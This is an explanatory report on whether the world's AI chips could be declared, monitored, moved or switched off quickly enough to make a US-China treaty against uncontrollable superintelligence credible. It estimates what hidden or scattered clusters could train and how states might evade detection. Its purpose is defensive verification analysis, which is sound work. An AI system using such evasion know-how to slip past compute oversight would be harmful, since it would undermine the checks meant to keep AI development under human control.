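# Can the World's AI Chips Be Put under Secure Custody Fast Enough for a Treaty to Be Credible?

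## What custody of AI chips means and why treaty proposals depend on it

Custody of artificial intelligence (AI) chips is a proposed arms-control measure, and no government has signed a treaty that requires it. States would keep the processors that power advanced AI in known facilities, where rival states could confirm what the processors are doing or that they are switched off. The chips could remain privately owned. The idea comes from researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task, which they call superintelligence, and who doubt that anyone could control it. They argue that the United States and China would stop racing towards superintelligence only if each could check on the other.

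Two proposals go into the most detail. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published an example treaty with article-by-article commentary, here called the MIRI agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario of a US-China deal to slow AI down. The MIRI agreement would halt the growth of AI capabilities, perhaps for decades, while Plan A would let them grow under supervision. Both depend on finding nearly all of the world's AI chips soon after signing.

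### Why the proposals go after chips

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic inside large AI models, mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. Analysts usually measure these chips against Nvidia's H100, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their speed. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

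Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through chips, which adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. An H100 working at a realistic pace performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single chip would have needed about 95 years, while two thousand chips would need two and a half weeks. By 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, each of which would take one H100 more than three centuries. The chips in a training run must also exchange results constantly over fast links, so there is good reason to put them in the same building. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing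 AI.

Code and ideas are much harder to keep track of than chips because they are so easy to copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many such models for anyone to download. The draft does not try to recall them and only limits how much further training anyone may give them.

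AI chips are physical goods that, unlike software, can't be copied over the internet, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that sits beside the processor. China is building its own supply chain, so production is less concentrated than it was, but a treaty body would still have only a few factories to watch.

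This case for chips holds only while dangerous training needs many of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

### The rules of the MIRI agreement

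The draft treaty sets rules for training runs according to their size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. For models that predate the treaty, the ban on further training starts at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call these figures best guesses. They set the upper limit slightly below the compute used to train the leading models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

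A limit on training FLOP is of little use if nobody can monitor the chips. Article V, on "chip consolidation", is meant to solve this problem. It applies to every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. This threshold follows from the treaty's training limits, which put training under supervision above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. Sixteen H100s, calculating with 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore do training that is supposed to be supervised, but it would be very slow to do training that is banned. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in under three hours.

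Scher and colleagues expect the threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce because small clusters are hard to find, and they say it might have to drop to 8. Their definition of a cluster is meant to keep owners from avoiding the threshold by splitting a cluster up. Chips belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together on a task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, measured clusters by speed alone. The November text adds a limit on memory, which is meant to block training spread across many small sets of chips that are each legal on their own.

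Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, a state would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so a state could not account for missing chips just by saying it had scrapped them.

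Consolidating AI chips would leave most of the computing power where it is. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become monitored facilities under their existing private owners, provided that someone can fit them with the necessary security. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a manageable number of larger sites. Their owners would still own the chips and would use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing firms already do.

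Article VII governs what the chips may do once they are in a declared facility. Inspectors would be on site continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matches the operator's account. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power the chips down and let inspectors keep verifying that they stay off.

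The two versions of the draft differ on who verifies compliance. The earlier one assigned this to an international agency under a 15-member council. In the November text, the council starts with only the United States and China. Each has a veto and runs its own verification alongside the common technical body. This arrangement is less equal, but probably closer to what either government would accept, because neither has to rely on a third party's word about the other's chips.

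### The rules of Plan A

Plan A is a scenario and has no treaty text. The accompanying announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the plan's term for the deal, a "verified slowdown".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, divides the chip rules into three steps. The two states first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They direct the few firms that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides check that the firms comply. The states then establish common knowledge of where all existing chips are, using the visibility of giant data centres and the customer records of firms such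 as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Finally, the states move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may enter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts less weight on relocation. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he describes each side declaring its big data centres and letting the other inspect them. The two accounts may be compatible, since a licensed site could be an existing data centre with auditors in it. But relocating nearly all chips would cost far more and take far longer than declaring them.

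Plan A requires more openness than the MIRI agreement. Developers would publish what happens in their research clusters, including continuously updated logs, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo argues that an auditor who visits once a month leaves a month for cheating, and that a handful of officials might not recognise dangerous research, whereas rival companies would. Under Plan A, each side must also be able to destroy the data centres the other builds after the deal, either through chips that stop working when the rival stops sending a code, or by building in third countries (Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American sites and Canada for Chinese ones). This is meant to ensure that, if the deal collapses, everyone isn't left with far more computing power than they had at the start.

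### Four degrees of custody

"Custody" can therefore mean quite different things, and estimates of how fast it could happen are worthless unless they specify which.

| Degree | What a rival learns | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Where the owner claims the chips are | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | All AI-relevant chips |
| Monitored in place | That the chips are there, and what they are doing | Large data centres | Large data centres, as Kokotajlo describes the plan |
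| Physically moved | That the chips have gone to a site it can watch | Small clusters, and sites that inspectors cannot secure | Nearly all chips, as Astral Codex Ten describes the plan |
| Switched off and sealed | That the chips are idle | Any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | No such rule in either account |

A declaration alone barely counts as custody. It gives the other side a list to check and requires little more than paperwork.

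Both proposals call for monitoring most of the world's computing power in place, which requires equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one design. Technicians put a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data secret, but an auditor can later choose a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the rules. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, describes similar taps but checks only random samples, to keep the burden low. Neither design requires one state to trust chips that the other supplied.

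This equipment is not yet installed in the world's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, and Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for Plan A's version. A treaty signed tomorrow would have to start with human inspectors or with switching the chips off.

Moving chips to fewer sites gives inspectors fewer places to cover, but they still have to monitor what the chips are doing. Switching chips off is technically the simplest degree of custody, because an inspector who can see that a hall draws no power does not need to understand the software. Seals can then show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals in place. However, switching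 the chips off also stops all their useful work, including running today's AI services, which both proposals are meant to preserve.

### Why not monitor the chips remotely?

Scher and colleagues concluded that consolidating AI chips is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them. They considered leaving the chips in place and having them report their own location and activity, which would be far less trouble, but today's chips lack the necessary tracking software. Owners would have to install it through an update, and an owner with something to hide could decline. The security of current chips is also unlikely to withstand a determined state, which might extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location.

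Better hardware could change this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chip-based controls able to resist covert cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions that might still work could be available in months. The controls would then have to be put into the chips. Waiting for new chips to replace old ones might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting could take one or two, but only if somebody is already tracking the chips. For existing chips, the quick route to remote monitoring therefore starts with physical custody.

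Physical access also helps if the treaty fails. A state can more easily disable chips that sit in a few known places, and knowing this may deter others from cheating. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about new data centres. A coded kill switch could shut them down without violence, but either side might suspect a hidden way around it, so Plan A also calls for building them on foreign soil as a cruder safeguard.

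### What would make a treaty credible

No inspection system will find every chip. A workable standard is that a treaty is credible if each party can believe that the other's undeclared compute would not win it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to overpower all other states, before being found. This depends on both how fast a hidden project could advance and how long it could expect to stay hidden, so a treaty can tolerate slower detection if hidden projects would also advance more slowly.

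The two proposals judge the danger of unmonitored chips differently. Scher and colleagues argue that it depends on the absolute number of these chips, regardless of their share of the world's stock. Kokotajlo argues that the share matters, because if enough computing power is in the open, the remainder is too small to overtake the open projects. Each view suits its own plan. Under a halt, nobody can legally advance AI, so a hidden project has no competitors to outrun and needs only enough time. Under Plan A, it must beat competitors with far more chips, although it could also read their published research. A hidden cluster that Plan A could tolerate might therefore make a halt fail.

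In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and infers that cheating would not be worth attempting. A reader of its blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. The objection shows that, even if the estimate is right, a treaty can be credible in the sense used here and still tempt a state to cheat.

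A government can act in good faith and still fail to convince its rivals. Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that a government has overlooked from those it has concealed, and a rival may be unable to tell which it is dealing with. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese government that wants a deal but has lost track of chips smuggled into the country. The US government would assume that those chips were in a secret project.

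Whether custody can meet this standard depends on coverage, completeness and speed. Coverage is the share of all AI computing power that is in custody on a given date. Completeness, a term from IAEA nuclear inspections, means that a declaration leaves nothing out, while correctness means that what it contains is true. Suppose a state declares 990,000 chips and inspectors count every one. Coverage is 99% if the state owns a million chips, but only 76% if it owns 1.3 million. The inspectors' count would be the same in both cases, so evidence about the total must come from outside the declared sites.

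Speed matters because chips can do a lot of training before they are monitored. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit on training in under 12 days, so a cluster that size could complete ten such runs if it went unmonitored for the full 120 days. Their timetable therefore starts with the largest clusters on the first day.

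## How much undeclared compute a treaty could tolerate

Coverage of 98.5% sounds reassuring, but a rival would want to know what the missing chips could do. Two formulas help to answer that. One gives the amount of computing power outside custody:

undeclared compute = (1 − coverage) × total stock

The other gives the time that a set of chips needs for a training run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

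Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data.

### What a hidden cluster could train

The MIRI agreement sets a threshold of 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the theoretical speed of an H100 at 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second when it calculates with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform about 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision starts, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts.

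Suppose a treaty accounts for 98.5% of AI chips, as the AI Futures Project expects of Plan A. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a world total of 20.2 million chips, drawn from sales and ownership data. If we treat these as H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% is 303,000 H100s. If one state had all of them in a single data centre, they would perform 3×10^20 FLOP per second and pass 10^24 FLOP in 56 minutes.

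The same cluster could repeat the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, in 19 days. That run took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Some 2026 models probably took more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic. The hidden cluster would need 50 days for a run of that size.

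| Hidden H100s in one cluster | Share of 20.2 million | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00008% | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 303,000 | 1.5% | 56 minutes | 19 days |

The times in the table are based on 50% utilisation, which is optimistic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 30% for a leading data centre, which would make every time two-thirds longer. An increase from 56 minutes to about 93 hardly matters.

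The formulas can also be used to calculate the coverage a treaty needs to prevent a given training run. If all the missing chips could be in one cluster, the treaty would need 99.92% coverage to keep them from repeating the Grok 4 run within a year. It would need 99.99992% to keep them below 10^24 FLOP for two years, which no count of chips is likely to reach. A treaty with a limit that low has to rely on the missing chips being scattered.

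The remainder could also be larger than 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips may be unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in six days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if coverage stays at 98.5%, the missing 1.5% will therefore contain more chips each year until a treaty controls production.

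### What changes if the chips are scattered

The 303,000 chips would make about 19,000 groups of 16. The danger is that these groups would work together, since any one working alone would still need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and could not come near the compute of the Grok 4 training run.

In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, which is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years. With newer methods such as DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites share and average their changes. This cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500 but slightly lowers the model's quality.

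Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a single data centre to get the same result. By the same extrapolation, the 19,000 groups would need about seven times as much. They would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over six hours and match the Grok 4 run in just over four months.

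That probably overstates what a cheater could do, since a group of 16 chips has too little memory to hold a very large model. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator that accounts for this limit, and it shows efficiency falling and costs rising steeply as the number of sites grows. He still concludes that scattered clusters, each too small to need registration, could exceed every training limit that governments or researchers have proposed. His larger cases are extrapolations. The largest published DiLoCo training run used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half of what the MIRI agreement would allow.

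A few large sites would lose much less. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run split across a dozen large sites thousands of kilometres apart. If the hidden chips were in 30 clusters of about 10,000 each, the same rule implies only a twofold loss, so the Grok 4 run would take a little over five weeks. A state hiding chips would have to choose between a few large sites, which train better, and many small ones, which are harder to find.

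This inefficiency helps inspectors. A scattered project needs more chips for the same result, so a register that already accounts for nearly all chips hinders it more. Rahman counts chip tracking among the best countermeasures, along with whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft's memory limit is another countermeasure. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must register even if its chips are slow. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, all of which need technicians who might reveal the project.

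### An absolute standard and a relative one

Whether 98.5% is enough depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty could set an absolute standard, under which no hidden cluster can cross a fixed training limit, or a relative one, which requires only that a hidden project stay far behind the monitored ones.

If the missing chips were all in one place, 98.5% coverage would fail the absolute standard within an hour, and it would still fail under a looser limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with fixed ceilings on training. The lowest ceiling is the MIRI agreement's 10^24 FLOP, and the two highest are 10^27 FLOP, which the hidden cluster would pass in 39 days.

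The same coverage could pass the relative standard. It would leave 66 chips in custody for every one outside, although this ratio overstates the gap because no single developer has all the monitored chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a hidden project with 1.5% would have between a tenth and a seventh as much. The training compute of leading models grows about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the hidden project would be 14 to 17 months behind. The lag might be shorter, because OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers, while a secret project could put all its chips into research.

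Plan A needs only the relative standard, as Kokotajlo's argument about shares implies. But it also deliberately slows the monitored projects. A cheater stays behind them only if they keep advancing, or can speed up again when someone discovers the cheating. The more the plan slows them, the less undeclared compute it can tolerate.

A halt has to meet the absolute standard, because a hidden project that is 14 months behind needs only 14 months to catch up if the monitored projects stand still. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that even when a large share of chips is easy to track, the untracked ones may undermine the restrictions if there are enough of them in absolute terms. The MIRI agreement therefore has to ensure that the chips it misses are few and scattered, and stay that way.

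Both standards assume that the hidden project must train its own model. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model already existed, a cluster below the 16-chip threshold might be enough to run a stolen copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and inspectors might have no way to confirm that every copy was gone. Limits on training therefore have to take effect before anyone trains such a model.

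### How fast the tolerable remainder shrinks

Better algorithms and training data keep shrinking the largest cluster that a treaty can safely ignore, but nobody knows how fast. Scher and colleagues assume a factor of 3 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average across ability levels and 16 from the median, and predicts about 20 for the following year. These figures are all for unrestricted research. For the MIRI agreement, which restricts research, Rahman assumes 1.5 after corresponding with its drafters.

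| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Source | Time until one H100 can do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under the treaty | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 14 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for one year | 11 months |

The estimates are shaky because developers often keep their training compute secret and because models soon reach top scores on the tests that measure their ability. Some evidence also suggests that small clusters benefit less from progress. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed 6-fold in tiny training runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. If most progress follows this pattern, the headline rates exaggerate what 16 hidden chips would gain. But the experiment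 used far less compute than any run a treaty would restrict, so the pattern may not hold for larger runs.

Better algorithms weaken the relative standard less. If the monitored developers publish their methods, as Plan A requires, both sides benefit and the ratio between them stays about the same. The hidden project would still reach any given level of ability eventually, so Plan A's lead only provides more time before that happens.

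Training across distant sites is also improving quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At the end of 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading runs, and Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organizers struggle to gather enough chips. A state with 303,000 hidden chips would not have that problem. The absolute standard is much closer to failing than the factor of 1,000 suggests, because the largest of these runs had already used about 6×10^23 FLOP, and one more doubling would exceed the MIRI agreement's limit.

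Progress in distributed training has also weakened the draft's definition of a cluster, which relies partly on links faster than 25 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, with the conventional method, two data centres training a small model together need a link of 198 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy 95% of the time. With the new method, they need 3.3 gigabits per second. Such training would still be illegal, because the draft also covers any chips that work together on a task. However, MIRI admits that the owner of a small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

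### Is a limit of 16 chips too strict?

One reader of MIRI's proposal argued that the limit could safely be higher, because the largest training runs, at 5×10^26 FLOP, have not caused a catastrophe. On this view, a treaty could allow any cluster too slow to repeat such a run. The reader assumed a slower number format than the table above and calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years. Even with algorithms ten times better, 64 H100s would need about 50 years, so the reader suggested a limit of 64. Other proposals are also looser than MIRI's, including two listed by Koopmanschap and Barten that would start licensing at the computing speed of roughly 50 and 500 H100s.

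MIRI replied that the dispute is really about the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, from which the 16-chip limit follows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends that ban on the grounds that nobody knows how much FLOP superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. MIRI also expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today. A two-year training run on 16 chips would be longer than any before it, and someone might notice it, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small.

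The reader's case depends on how long algorithms take to become ten times better. That would take almost six years at the 1.5-fold yearly rate that Rahman assumes under the treaty, and a limit of 64 H100s looks reasonable for a while. It would take one year at Epoch AI's best guess for unrestricted research. After three years at that rate, algorithms would be a thousand times better, and 64 H100s could match the Grok 4 run in about three months. A higher limit is therefore safe only if the restrictions on research work. Another commenter thought that 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a day, might be enough for superintelligence. No limit on clusters could prevent that, and the commenter advised designing a plan that does not depend on preventing it.

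## What sales and ownership records reveal about where chips are

A state could leave chips out of its declaration, so a treaty needs an independent estimate of how many AI chips exist. The best public estimate comes from *AI Chip Sales*, one of several open databases in which Epoch AI tracks AI chips, their owners, the countries they end up in and the large data centres that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten took their world total of 20.2 million from this work. Most of these chips can be traced to an owner, but far fewer to an address.

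### Counting chips from company accounts

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so the number has to be estimated from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database describes splitting that revenue between chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the revenue was $102.3 billion. If all of it had come from H100s at $28,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 3.7 million. But Epoch AI's assumed price for 2024 ranges from $25,000 to $32,000, and that uncertainty alone would put the total anywhere from 3.2 million to 4.1 million.

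Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip firm Broadcom, so the estimate combines Broadcom's statements about revenue with a guess at what each TPU costs to make. The estimate for Amazon relies on one useful disclosure and the size of its data centres. In most of the resulting 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The totals leave out some smaller chip designers and don't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, though Epoch AI expects scrapping to matter little because most chips are new.

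In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The revenue model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is impressively close for an outside estimate. But it undercounted Blackwells by 460,000, or about 15%. Each Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the shortfall is about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. To confirm that it had 98.5% of the world's chips, a treaty body would have to know the total to within about 1.5%, so a 15% error on one product line is far too large. Nvidia's own shipping records could presumably provide an accurate count of its chips.

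### What it means to trace a chip to its owner

The ownership figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use describe the end of 2025:

| Owner | Millions | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power, or 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, brings the total to 15.7 million. These figures measure computing power, but inspectors would count physical chips, and the two numbers can differ a lot. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents were only about 520,000 physical chips.

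"Traced" here means that chips were attributed to owners using company-level data; nobody followed the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates, such as 21% of the revenue for Microsoft, and compares the result with what Microsoft and Meta report spending on buildings and equipment. This gives a plausible total for each company but no serial numbers. CoreWeave's figure is firmer, since the company publishes its power capacity and has published chip counts, but a treaty inspector couldn't use it as a register of chips either.

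Even the best public dataset can get the world total wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the institute found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was about as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which is what inspectors would be looking for under a treaty.

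The stock has also grown since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of recent findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world would have had roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026. Missing 1.5% of them would leave about 750,000 outside custody, rather than 303,000. A cluster of that size could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about eight days.

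### From an owner to an address

Even if a treaty's enforcers know that Google owns a quarter of the world's AI computing power, they still have to find the buildings that house its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location, and an American owner doesn't imply an American site, because the big cloud companies also build abroad. The owner often isn't the user, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and outside investors own part of some large sites.

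A separate database tracks the data centres that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes a search through news reports, company statements, satellite images and local permits. Air-quality permits are especially useful because data centres have backup diesel generators that pollute. This work had located 44% of the world's AI chips by September 2026 and 46% by December 3, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. The 90% interval for the latest figure is wide, from 30% to 79%.

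According to Epoch AI, 99 sites make up that 46%. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world's total if the stock is near 50 million. If a treaty began with the biggest data centres, inspectors could reach a large share of computing power by visiting relatively few sites. The rest will take longer to reach, because Epoch's database mostly covers the United States and sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it often misses those below 100 megawatts. At the density of the five largest sites, 100 megawatts is enough for about 110,000 H100-equivalents, so a site below that threshold can still be too large for a treaty to ignore.

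Some chips are not yet in a data centre. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start running. With a three-month lag and 2.6-fold yearly growth, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold would still be on its way. CoreWeave is quicker, but at the end of 2025 about 8% of its computing power was still waiting to be switched on. Nvidia held a further $21 billion of inventory, which the sales figures exclude. A treaty that asked states to declare only their data centres would miss all of this.

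The two databases roughly agree after adjusting for the lag. If all 99 sites were as dense as the top five, they would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents, which at 46% coverage implies 37 million installed worldwide. The other database's total is 50 million, and taking off a fifth for the lag leaves 40 million. The close match is partly luck, because the interval on coverage is very wide, but the site data don't suggest a very different total.

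### What private records could add

Companies and governments have much better records than the public does. The sales ledgers of server makers and distributors would matter most. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers made up only 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most of the servers and know the next buyer. Cloud companies must know which machines are in which hall to run customers' work on them. Warranty and repair files could show where a particular chip was on a date after its sale, which a sales ledger can't.

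Tax files might help with small owners that no financial analyst follows, because a company that writes off the cost of its servers has to account for them as assets. Customs files cover movements across borders, and comparing two countries' files can expose discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Investigators can use such a discrepancy to decide which trade route to examine, but not to determine where the servers went. We can only guess how far all these records together would narrow the gap, since nobody seems to have published an attempt to match them.

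There also seems to be no public survey of which governments could compel firms to provide these records for a chip register. States can generally demand customs, tax and business records from firms on their own territory. The United States is in the strongest position because it is home to Nvidia and the five largest owners. Its export rules already require exporters to keep transaction records for five years and produce them on request. According to the think tank IFP, a newer rule on sales to China also requires licence applicants to certify to the Commerce Department's export-control office that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers. But these powers concern exports, and a chip that Microsoft buys for a site in Iowa needs no licence. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) points out that existing laws make detailed data hard to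 collect even for smuggling.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for production records from the chip industry's key suppliers. China has the same power over firms on its territory, but its Data Security Law of 2021 bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without government approval. American officials would see Chinese records only if the Chinese government chose to share them.

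### Where the records are weakest

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" group belong to many owners. Tesla has disclosed 120,000. At least dozens of smaller cloud firms rent out AI chips, and many of those outside the United States work on government-promoted "sovereign AI" projects. Such projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such cloud firms in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents in total. The remaining 2.4 million or so would then belong to owners that are smaller still or in other parts of the world.

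Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about a million chips unaccounted for rests on their judgement that investigators could trace much of this group. The large number of small owners is a reason to be wary of that judgement. A university with two standard eight-chip servers reaches the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100s. A purchase that small would never show up in a financial analyst's estimate, though it should be in the server maker's sales records.

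Even a complete register of chip owners goes out of date when chips are resold. Epoch AI assumes, for instance, that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older chips during 2023. Those chips might be scrap, in storage, or running in someone else's servers, but a register built from sales records would still list CoreWeave as the owner.

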